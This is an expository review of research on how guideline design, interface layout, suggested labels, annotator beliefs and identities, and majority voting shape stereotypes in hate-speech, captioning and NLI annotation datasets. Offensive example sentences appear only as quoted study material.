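*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive guidelines for subjective tasks in natural language processing (NLP). Descriptive guidelines invite annotators to give their own views, which suits a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful. Prescriptive guidelines ask annotators to apply one view that the dataset's designers have written down, which suits a company that wants a filter to enforce its content policy. Röttger and colleagues criticise most datasets for doing neither, so that their labels record neither a range of opinions nor a consistent policy.

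In their experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement that Khan and Fu used for faces, was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.15 with the short definition and 0.78 with the detailed guidelines. The short definition alone therefore did not improve agreement.

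High agreement shows that annotators followed the rules, but the rules themselves may contain a stereotype. Under descriptive guidelines, an annotator who sees immigrants as hostile may think the earlier post complaining that they "come here and take over" is fair and mark it harmless, yet call the same sentence hateful if it were about Christians. A prescriptive rule that treats a claim of any group "taking over" as hateful would prevent that belief from affecting the label. But a rule that exempts complaints about immigration as political opinion would build the stereotype into the labels, including those from annotators who would otherwise have marked the post hateful.

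Descriptive guidelines cannot stop annotators from relying on a stereotype, but they can prevent it from becoming the only answer in the dataset if the designers recruit people with different beliefs, including immigrants, and keep each person's answers. Disagreement between annotators is then part of the result, whereas under prescriptive guidelines it points to a mistake or a gap in the rules.

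No guidelines cover every post. Röttger and colleagues accept that annotators will use their own judgment when they don't, and that biases may persist even where a rule applies. They cite an earlier experiment in which prompts about a tweet's dialect reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but did not eliminate it.

### Examples that annotators copy

Guidelines usually include worked examples, which can influence annotators in ways the designers did not intend. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks, most of them made up of questions that crowdworkers wrote after reading instructions. The instructions contained about eight examples on average. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common wording pattern in those examples and counted how often it appeared in the finished dataset.

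On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the items crowdworkers wrote. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension benchmark, about 36% of the instruction examples and about 59% of the collected questions asked for a name, with wording such as "What is the name".

Parmar and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the tasks themselves call for such questions. Benchmarks for similar tasks had different dominant patterns, which corresponded to their own instructions. And in a test on two of the benchmarks, the dominant pattern was much rarer when crowdworkers received instructions without examples.

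These were patterns of wording, such as starting a question with "how long", and were unrelated to social groups. The study therefore shows that designers can influence the data, but not that they pass on stereotypes this way. Hate-speech guidelines could do so if every example of a threat came from a Muslim and annotators then looked harder for threats in posts by Muslims. But the study's finding may not carry over to that kind of labeling, because its crowdworkers were writing questions and had more opportunity to copy than people who choose between "hate" and "not hate".

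### Screen layout and suggested answers

The arrangement of the questions affects annotators' answers even when the definitions and examples are identical. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five versions of a task. All completed the same tutorial, and each group then labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language.

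| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

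Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Classifiers trained on single-screen labels made noticeably different predictions about which tweets were offensive from those trained on labels from the other four layouts, whose predictions were mostly similar to one another.

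Beck (2025) reports in *Improving Annotation Quality* that annotators also became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as a task went on.

Kern and colleagues report results for all tweets together, so their findings don't show stereotyping. But layout can create a false difference between groups. If one dataset contains posts about Muslims, another contains posts about Christians, and their designers used different screens, the screens alone could produce a gap of several points. The same could happen within a single dataset if all the posts about one group came at the end of the task.

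Suggested answers are more likely to introduce stereotypes, because the software that makes the suggestions may have learned those stereotypes already. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check such suggestions. Their 2,784 participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure supplied with each table was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves but presented them as an AI system's output.

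Half of the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This small extra effort led them to reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Attitudes mattered more, as people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the task's definitions to recognise. Emissions tables involve no social groups, so applying this result to stereotypes is an extrapolation. Still, the suggested label "nurse" for the woman in the white coat seems closer to the second kind of error, because it looks plausible and the annotator has to consider what the photograph shows to reject it.

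Adding more annotators may not reduce errors from suggested labels, because all the annotators see the same suggestions. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors in pre-labelled data were more systematic than the errors of people working without suggestions. They warn that agreement between annotators can then make the labels seem better than they are.

### Describing people in free text

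When annotators write their own descriptions, stereotypes can affect the style as well as the content. Social psychologists use the term linguistic bias for a systematic difference in word choice that depends on the social group of the person described. In one form, linguistic expectancy bias, writers tend to describe someone who fits a stereotype in abstract terms ("He is professional and clean-cut") and someone who does not in concrete terms ("He served a drink").

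An abstract description suggests a lasting trait, while a concrete one reports a single occasion. If annotators write that a white fireman "is brave" and that a Black woman in the same uniform "is holding a hose", both descriptions may be fair, but only the first credits the person with a lasting quality.

Otterbacher (2018), in *Social Cues, Social Biases*, tested for this bias with 12 photographs of smiling people in uniform. The photographs showed one Black woman, one Black man, one white woman and one white man for each of three jobs (bartender, firefighter and police officer). Crowdworkers described the photographs in their own words. Half of the tasks also displayed the same three "popular tags" with every photograph ("smile", "strong" and "clever"), which Otterbacher had invented to hint at the purpose of the task. Otterbacher analyzed 1,260 descriptions, all by white native English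 speakers, and measured abstraction mainly by the percentage of strongly subjective words.

Without the tags, workers used more subjective words for white bartenders than for Black ones. Race accounted for about 6% of the variation, and neither race nor gender made a significant difference for the other two jobs. With the tags, the racial difference among bartenders remained, and workers also used more subjective words for male bartenders and firefighters than for female ones. They were less likely to mention the character or mood of women and of Black people in those two jobs, with odds ratios between 0.68 and 0.77, where 1 means no difference. White male workers also described white men more abstractly than they described everyone else, which they had not done without the tags.

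The results only partly match the theory's predictions, which were based on American employment figures, though Otterbacher finds the match striking. Since 56% of bartenders were women, there should have been no gender difference for bartenders, yet one appeared once workers saw the tags. There should have been a difference for police officers, only 14% of whom were women, but there was none. In earlier work, Otterbacher had found more subjective language for pictures of women than of men and had regarded that as stereotypical too, so a difference in either direction could be interpreted as a stereotype.

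Each combination of job, race and gender also had only one photograph, so workers may have described the white bartenders differently because of their poses or the bars behind them. This matters less for measuring the effect of the tags, because both sets of workers saw the same photographs. Even so, many people associate the word "strong" with men, so workers may have found it easier to build on that tag when the picture showed a man. The tags changed the descriptions more for some groups than for others, although all 12 photographs had the same three tags.

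### Guesses in photo captions

Flickr30K is a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions written by crowdworkers. Developers have used it widely to train programs that write captions. Its makers believed that the descriptions contained only information available from the image. Van Miltenburg (2016) looked through part of the collection in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* and found many descriptions containing information that was not available from the image.

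Workers describing a photograph sometimes add details that it doesn't show. Van Miltenburg calls these additions unwarranted inferences and sorts them into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. For example, one photograph shows a young blonde woman and a bald man with folded arms, facing each other. One worker described only that. Two others called the man her boss, one of them adding that he was scolding her, and another wrote that a manager was talking to an employee about job performance. Workers also often called dark-skinned people African-American, regardless of where the picture was taken, and described adults near children as their parents.

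Many of these guesses have little to do with stereotypes about groups. A worker who writes that people sitting in a gym are watching a game is guessing from the location. The boss caption looks more serious, but it describes only one picture. A fair test would need a similar photograph of a woman with folded arms facing a young man, to see whether workers also called her the boss.

Van Miltenburg counted how often descriptions mentioned a baby's ethnicity. Among 697 pictures whose descriptions contained the word "baby", 504 showed white babies, 66 Asian babies and 36 Black babies. A search for phrases such as "black baby" or "Asian baby" found mentions of ethnicity for 5 of the white babies (about 1%), 3 of the Asian babies (5%) and 4 of the Black babies (11%). The contrast is large, but it depends on a dozen pictures, and the search would have missed other wording. The pattern is also slightly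 different from a stereotype, because the workers ascribed no trait to Black babies but treated white as the default that didn't need mentioning.

Van Miltenburg suggested training on descriptions from several languages, so that a model would rely less on what stands out to people in one country. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) gives some reason to doubt this remedy. It reports unwarranted inferences throughout Dutch and German descriptions as well, especially about women with infants, whom workers often took to be the mothers. One German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians. Collecting more descriptions of the same picture should reduce the influence of an unusual inference like that, but it would do little about an assumption that people in all three countries share.

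### Sentences about unseen photographs

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) reuses captions from Flickr30K. It contains 570,000 pairs of sentences, used to train programs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers read a caption without seeing the photograph, then wrote a new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, might be true, or was definitely false. Since they had only the original caption, they had to supply any further details from their own expectations.

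Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked for stereotypes in these new sentences. They measured how strongly a word in the original caption, such as "women", went with a word in the sentence written for it, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) × P(w₂)) ]

Here P(w₁) is the frequency of the caption word, P(w₂) is the frequency of the new word, and P(w₁, w₂) is how often they occur together. If the two words were unrelated, the fraction would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. If "gossip" appeared after captions about women four times as often as expected by chance, the PMI would be log 4. Rudinger and colleagues ranked the words by PMI, left out pairings that occurred fewer than five times, and tested whether the top associations could be due to chance.

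For sentences that might be true, the ten words most closely tied to "women" included "gossip", "husbands" and "bridesmaids", while the list for "men" included "engineers" and "thieves". All five associations passed the test. Gender stereotypes also appeared in the sentences that workers wrote as definitely true or definitely false, but they seemed strongest in those that might be true. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking for a sentence that "might be true" encourages people to use stereotypes. If so, the designers contributed to the problem by asking for guesses, although the study did not compare this with a different request.

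The stereotypes in some sentences are clear without statistics. One caption described an African American man looking at butchered meat, and a worker who had to write something false wrote "A black man is in jail". Another caption described Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, and a worker who had to write something that might be true wrote "The Muslims are terrorists".

The label on the second pair is correct under the task's rules, because the caption neither confirms nor rules out the claim. The stereotype is in the sentence the annotator wrote. A model can therefore learn to associate Muslims with terrorism from a dataset whose labels pass every check.

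PMI favours rare words, and the published lists rank words without giving the size of each association. PMI also does not control for the scene each caption describes. "Shrimp", "rice" and "cooks" were among the top five words for "Asian man", which Rudinger and colleagues see as part of a biased association of Asians with food. But if many of the captions about Asian men described food markets, a worker with no stereotype in mind might have mentioned rice too. A better test would change only "Asian man" to "white man" in the same caption and ask new workers to continue it. Most of the lists for race are even harder to interpret, because workers who needed a false sentence often replaced one race with another.

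### Who decides what a label means

The studies so far assume that the task's designer is a researcher who can design it freely. In commercial labelling, the designer is usually a client who pays another company to do the work. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two such companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers.

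One project at the Sofia company involved face recognition for mobile phones. The client emailed annotators instructions to mark every face as male or female, assign it to an age band and choose an ethnicity from "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". Around 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, a region that does not appear on the list. None of the project's annotators questioned the categories. The annotator who managed the project told the researchers that everything was clear, and the company's founder said they usually obeyed whatever the client said.

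Annotators who are free to choose may still be guided by what they think the client wants. When the Buenos Aires company once had to invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, its staff tried to guess what the client would value. Miceli and colleagues conclude that researchers have paid too much attention to annotators' personal biases and too little to the people who give them instructions. Their criticism is reasonable, but the evidence comes from a few workplaces and the researchers did not compare any labels.

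Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, extended the work to three online platforms that employ people in Venezuela. They analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people. Many instructions assumed an American point of view. For example, "foreign language" meant any language except English, and "mail truck" covered only US Postal Service vehicles. One task gave Latin American workers an American list of races, which made no sense to many of them. They could choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify a person's race.

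A worker called Gonzalo described a hate-speech task in which the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful. Workers who disagreed would have their answers marked wrong. The people the sentence attacks were doing the labelling, but their view could not enter the dataset.

*The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar account of religion. Ahmed's research team observed six annotators in Bangladesh, three Hindu and three Muslim, as they rated more than 4,000 posts about religious conflict for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 10. One post said that hijab and peace were hard to put together and that people should "pick one and ban the other". Under the rules, annotators had to check whether a post explicitly threatened violence or attacked a named group. This pushed a young woman towards a score of 2 or 3, but she recognised the post as the kind of sentence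 that had preceded killings.

Ahmed's essay describes one room in detail but contains no measurements. Neither this case nor Gonzalo's meets the definition of an encoded stereotype by itself, because a rule that recognises only explicit threats may miss coded threats against Christians or Americans just as often. The labels would still favour some groups if hostility towards them tends to be explicit while hostility towards others is usually coded. To find out, researchers would have to compare matched posts about different groups.

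### Whose assumptions?

These cases support the objection that detailed guidelines merely replace the annotators' assumptions with the designers'. Röttger and colleagues would agree that this happens, since it is the purpose of prescriptive guidelines. They also concede that the chosen view may disregard minority opinions if designers leave marginalised people out of the process. The replacement can make matters worse in one respect, because the differing prejudices of twenty annotators will partly cancel out, whereas a bad rule that they all apply will put the same error in every answer.

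Röttger and colleagues reply that written guidelines make the assumption visible, so others can challenge it. This is a good argument for guidelines that the public can read, but commercial ones are often secret. The press obtained Facebook's 300-page rules for moderators through a whistleblower in 2021, and a client of the Sofia company asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish its labels for damaged cars because it considered them a strategic advantage. A client that keeps such labels secret is unlikely to be more open about how it defines hatred.

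Publishing the guidelines would still not show which rule produced which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators do not normally record this, and proposes that they should. With such a record, a researcher who found that posts about Muslims received lower hate scores than similar posts about Christians could trace the gap to a particular rule, or to annotators applying the same rule differently. The designers could then rewrite the rule.

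## Annotators' identities and beliefs

Two people who read the same guidelines may still label the immigration post differently. Suppose Latino annotators call it hateful more often than white annotators do. The gap may come from their identity, if Latino annotators have heard such sentences used against their own families and recognise a threat that other readers miss. It may instead come from general attitudes. If more of the white annotators think people should be free to say offensive things, they will mark fewer posts as hateful, whoever the posts are about. Or the white annotators may stereotype immigrants as hostile, and so take the complaint as a fair description.

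Labels for posts about immigrants encode a stereotype only if stereotyped beliefs about immigrants influenced the annotators. A gap between Latino and white annotators does not show that they did. A link between labels and support for free speech does not show it either, unless supporters of free speech are more lenient toward posts about immigrants than toward posts about other groups. A stereotype can also be present when there is no gap, because one that all annotators hold shifts all their labels by the same amount. To separate these explanations, researchers need the annotators' identities, general attitudes and beliefs about the group in question, as well as their labels for posts about several groups, and few studies have all of these.

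### Racist beliefs and toxicity ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured both the identities and the attitudes of 641 American crowdworkers. Of these, 85% were white and 13% Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. They all rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swear words that referred to no social group. The workers then answered questions about seven attitudes, such as empathy, respect for tradition and support for the freedom to say offensive things.

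Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means the two measures shared about a third of their variation. The annotators' own race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. The gap in offensiveness would account for only about 2% of the variation in those ratings, even in a pool with equal numbers of Black and white annotators, while racist beliefs accounted for 26%.

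The scale came from an established questionnaire on whether people deny that racial inequality exists or resent minorities. One of the posts read "Where is white history month?" Somebody who thinks that Black Americans no longer face discrimination will probably see nothing racist in that question. The scale and the ratings therefore partly measure the same opinion, which makes the high correlation less surprising. Unlike the survey by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, the scale has no questions about whether Black people are friendly or competent, so it measures hostility towards a group more directly than stereotypes about it.

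The AAE posts were a better test of prejudice because they did not attack anyone. Annotators with higher racist-belief scores rated them as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation. No attitude predicted how offensive annotators found these posts, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly. Still, annotators who scored high on racist beliefs gave lower ratings to attacks on Black people and slightly higher ones to AAE posts, whereas lenient annotators would have given lower ratings to both.

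The second study was closer to how people usually build datasets. A smaller pool of 173 annotators rated 571 posts from existing collections, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. To save time, Sap and colleagues measured each attitude with a single question. The table compares the two studies on how racist the anti-Black posts seemed to annotators.

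| Annotators' attitude | First study (correlation) | Second study (coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | −0.19 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | −0.14 (narrowly missed significance) |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | Not significant |
| Altruism | 0.44 | Not significant |

The columns are not on the same scale. The first study averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which evens out chance variation, while the second analysed single ratings and used cruder measures of attitudes. Some of the decline was therefore to be expected. But a real dataset also consists of single ratings, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide to how much annotators' attitudes affect its labels.

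For AAE, the second study found clearer effects of politics than of racist beliefs. Conservatives rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. Racist beliefs no longer predicted racism ratings, and their link with offensiveness narrowly missed significance. These AAE posts could contain swearing and slurs, so the political difference may have arisen because some annotators objected to those words rather than to the dialect. In the first study, conservative and traditionalist annotators had been more offended by swearing that had nothing to do with race. The political gap in racism ratings was also especially large for posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word.

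In what they describe as a pilot study, Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial tool for detecting toxic language. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of low scorers, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). For AAE posts, Perspective agreed more with annotators who valued "correct" English and tradition. They conclude that the tool seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as the high scorers do. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a correlation shows whether two sets of scores rank posts similarly, not whether either set is too low. It also doesn't show who labelled Perspective's training data.

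### Guessing income from a face

Comparing annotators with one another will not reveal a stereotype that most people share, but comparing the people they judge might. Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023) made both comparisons in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*. They chose 56 portraits from FairFace, four for each combination of seven ethnic groups and two sexes, all with neutral expressions and no glasses or hats. They recruited 98 people from 21 countries, with equal numbers from the same groups. Each participant saw 14 of the portraits, guessed each person's income on a slider from "low" to "high", and rated their warmth, competence, status and competitiveness towards others.

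The ethnicity of the person in the portrait explained about 35% of the variation in income guesses, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. The labellers' own ethnicity had no significant overall effect on these guesses, but the differences between portrait groups varied slightly from one ethnic group of labellers to another. Income guesses also rose with perceived status (a correlation of 0.77) and competence (0.54), but not with warmth.

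Haliburton and colleagues conclude that labellers' stereotypes influence their labels whatever their background, so a diverse pool may not be enough to remove the bias. The study's pool was balanced, yet income labels still differed sharply with the ethnicity of the face. The cause is uncertain, however, because there were only four portraits per combination, and differences in clothing or grooming could have coincided with ethnicity. Asking about perceived status is also nearly the same as asking about income, so someone who judged every face individually would probably give similar answers to both. Haliburton and colleagues plotted the guesses for each ethnic group but did not test which groups received higher or lower ones, partly because they did not want to pass judgment on particular groups. They therefore show that guesses varied with ethnicity, but not whether the differences followed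 known stereotypes.

One weakness of the study was that crowdworkers had guessed the ethnicity labels in FairFace. *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks* (Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 56 people who supplied photographs of themselves and their own demographic details. A new group of 98 labellers again guessed different incomes for different ethnic groups, and this time also for men and women. The ethnicity of the person pictured had nearly as large an effect as before, at 27%.

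In the repeat, however, the labellers' ethnicity had an overall effect on income guesses, and its combination with the portrait's ethnicity no longer mattered. An overall effect means that some groups of labellers guessed higher incomes for everybody, which might reflect how they used the slider or what counts as a high income where they live. Only an effect of the combination would suggest that labellers of different ethnicities treat particular groups differently. With 14 labellers per ethnic group, neither result is secure. Both studies support the conclusion that the face being judged affects the income label more than the labeller does.

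Haliburton and colleagues studied a task in which stereotypes have no obvious role. They asked 210 crowdworkers to draw boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street scenes, and accuracy also differed between ethnic groups on this task. They could not explain why, but differences in equipment, experience or working conditions are plausible causes. Groups of annotators can evidently differ for reasons other than their beliefs about what they label.

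### Group averages and individual annotators

*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared male and female annotators on four language tasks and found no significant differences. In *P1SCO* (2026), a dataset of social-media posts labelled for social qualities such as power, trust and status, men applied more labels per post than women, and women often chose "other" where men chose "status". Neither result concerns stereotypes about the people in the texts, but together they show that the effect of annotator gender depends on the task.

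Some of the conflict between studies disappears once differences in group averages are distinguished from predictions about individuals. Suppose that 65% of group A and 55% of group B would call a certain post offensive. Among 1,000 annotators from each group, 650 and 550 would do so, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. But the best guess for any one annotator in either group is "offensive", so knowing the annotators' groups does not change the guesses, which are right 60% of the time either way.

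In this example, group membership explains about 1% of the variation in answers, and two members of the same group agree only about one percentage point more often than two people from different groups. Yet the groups would produce different datasets. If 10,000 posts like this one each received a single label, annotators from group A would mark about 1,000 more of them as offensive than annotators from group B.

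*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which many people had judged the same items. One came from *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), whose annotators matched the US population by sex, age and race. No single socio-demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same item. Annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than annotators from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

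Wang and colleagues divide each label into three parts:

label = baseline for the item + shift for the annotator's group + individual remainder

The remainder covers everything about the annotator that their group does not predict. Averaging over n annotators reduces its variance from σ² to σ²/n but leaves the group shift unchanged, so averages over many people can reveal a shift that is almost invisible in single answers. When Wang and colleagues gave language models the annotators' demographic profiles, the models became little or no better at predicting individual answers, but clearly better at predicting the average answer to each item.

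Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. For instance, white annotators may be more likely on average to label AAE as toxic, but this need not be true of every white annotator. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group information helps a model predict how particular people label toxic comments, using about 112,000 labels from 5,002 annotators. Their basic model learned separate parameters for each person. They then added parameters shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. These did not significantly improve the predictions, and did no better than parameters shared by randomly assembled groups.

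Group information was unlikely to help much in that test, because the model had already seen about 20 labels from each annotator. Knowing that someone is a woman adds little if you know how she has answered before. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on five tasks, including judgments of offensiveness, politeness and safety, and tested it on annotators whose labels it had not seen. Adding their age, gender, race and education hardly improved its predictions over using the text alone.

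Demographics seemed to help the model with annotators in the training data, but the gains came mainly from people with unique combinations of characteristics. If only one annotator was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model could use her profile to identify her and learn her personal labeling habits. There was no consistent gain for people with common profiles.

These results are a reason not to treat an annotator as a representative of a group, but they do not show that groups label alike on average. The data also covered a broad range of texts, and Orlikowski and colleagues note that demographic differences seem strongest when the content concerns the annotators' own group.

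### Annotators who share the target's identity

Many researchers expect people to be more alert to attacks on their own group. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) tested this on about 136,000 hate-speech labels from more than 8,000 American crowdworkers. For each of 29 characteristics, such as being Muslim or gay, they took posts attacking people with that characteristic and compared the labels of annotators who shared it with those of annotators who did not. The labels differed significantly for 16 characteristics. Annotators who shared the characteristic saw more hate in ten cases and less in six.

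Most of these differences were mild. When the two sets of annotators disagreed, one set typically gave the higher label in no more than about 63% of cases, where an even split would be 50%. Effects were stronger for a few groups, including transgender people and Mormons, but some of these groups are small.

In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) examined posts about people of colour from the same collection. White annotators gave slightly higher hate scores on average than annotators of colour, the opposite of what would be expected if people were more alert to hate against their own group. The two groups also responded somewhat differently to the content of the posts, but this difference explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the pattern they shared. White annotators seemed to react more to openly violent language, and annotators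 of colour to remarks whose meaning depends on context. This finding is tentative because the word patterns changed when the researchers used a different method of representing text.

*Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) offers a more controlled comparison. Supporters and opponents of vaccination saw comments attacking either their own side or the other, and could flag them. They flagged 55.3% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4% of equivalent abuse aimed at the other. The gap was similar in both camps. Loyalty is enough to explain this result, without any stereotype about the other side.

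People outside an ethnic or other minority may see either less or more harm in posts about that group than its members do. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 toxicity ratings of posts about eight groups. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members to posts about Asians, and higher ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because two sets of three people from the same group would also disagree on some posts. But chance would not explain why outsiders gave lower ratings than members for some groups and higher ratings for others.

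Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating group members' ratings as the gold standard. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which involved two of the same researchers, makes that standard look less reliable. The paper studies reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group have adopted for friendly or proud use among themselves. Black, LGBTQ+ and female annotators judged 100 posts containing a slur against their own community and said, among other things, whether they would report each post as hate speech.

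Agreement within the communities was very low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.21 for a slur against women. In interviews, annotators connected their judgments to their upbringing and experiences. Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, and they received no training. The posts also gave few clues about who was speaking to whom, so some of the disagreement may be due to missing information. Even so, Chance and colleagues show that the judgments of one or two members are not enough to establish what a slur means to a community.

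### What a diverse pool can fix

Recruiting a diverse pool prevents one group's outlook from becoming the only one in the dataset. In the earlier example, an equal mix of annotators from A and B would mark 60% of posts offensive, while a pool from only one group would mark 65% or 55%. A diverse pool also lets designers discover such gaps if they record who gave each label. And it brings in knowledge that outsiders may lack, such as how to recognize posts that demean Asians or friendly uses of a slur.

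Mixing annotators from different backgrounds cannot remove a stereotype that all the groups share. If annotators from every background guess lower incomes for the same ethnic group, combining their labels will not correct the guesses. The income studies suggest that this happens but do not prove it, because other differences between the portraits may have affected the guesses.

Balancing demographics also does not balance beliefs. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, attitudes predicted ratings of anti-Black posts far better than race did, so two pools with identical demographics could produce quite different labels. For example, in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) asked nine college-age people with similar educations at a French university to guess patients' gender from details such as occupation,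 marital status and smoking, or answer "uncertain". Five relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that manual workers were men, and the other four mostly stayed neutral. Nine people are too few to show how common either habit is.

Designers could recruit by belief instead. Sap and colleagues suggest asking annotators a few questions about their attitudes and publishing the scores with the dataset. This would reveal more than demographics, though workers may hide unpopular opinions if they fear losing work. Choosing only annotators with approved views raises the same objection as prescriptive guidelines, that it builds the designers' outlook into the labels. It may also fail to prevent bias. Sap and colleagues point out that some makers of hate-speech datasets selected liberal annotators or supplied detailed definitions, and that researchers have still found bias against AAE in some of the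 existing datasets.

Recruitment is also difficult. When Haliburton and colleagues screened crowdworkers for the box-drawing task, 63.8% of those who responded were white and 2.4% were Southeast Asian, so they had to keep recruiting until each group was full. Even a diverse pool may not give each post a diverse set of annotators. If each post is labeled by three annotators chosen at random from a pool that is 13% Black, about two thirds of the posts will have no Black annotator.

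## Majority votes and disagreement

The usual argument for majority voting is that it cancels out individual bias. If one of three annotators dislikes immigrants and marks abuse of them as harmless, the other two will outvote that person. This works only if neither of them makes the same mistake about the same post.

### What voting removes

Suppose three annotators read a harmless post, and each wrongly flags it as hateful with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them flag it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

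P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 0.2, this comes to 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104, so voting removes about half of the errors. If p is 0.6, it comes to 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648, so the merged label is wrong more often than a single annotator would be. Adding annotators lowers the error rate further in the first case and raises it further in the second.

| Chance that one annotator wrongly flags the post | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
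|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 |

The bottom row could describe a pool in which one person in five knows that a phrase is harmless, perhaps because it is a friendly use of a reclaimed slur, and everyone else flags it. A majority vote of three annotators is right only if at least two of them know the phrase, so it is wrong with probability 0.896. Voting therefore makes an error more frequent when most annotators share it, although it reduces rare, independent errors.

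An average error rate doesn't show whether annotators make the same mistakes or different ones. If annotators each wrongly flag 20% of harmless posts and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three will roughly halve the error rate. But if they all flag the same posts, such as those in African American English, voting won't remove any of the errors.

Voting can also reduce the number of errors while making them more unequal. In an earlier example, annotators wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts about one group and 15% about another. If those errors are independent, a majority of three wrongly flags 0.7% and 6.1%. The gap shrinks from ten points to about five, but harmless posts about the second group go from being three times as likely to be flagged as those about the first to eight times as likely.

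The rule for breaking ties can also affect labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes AfriHate, a collection of hate-speech datasets in African languages. In five of the languages, some posts had four annotators, and two-two ties were labelled "hate". If each annotator independently has a 0.2 probability of wrongly flagging a harmless post, this rule mislabels the post with probability 0.181, compared with 0.104 for a majority vote of three.

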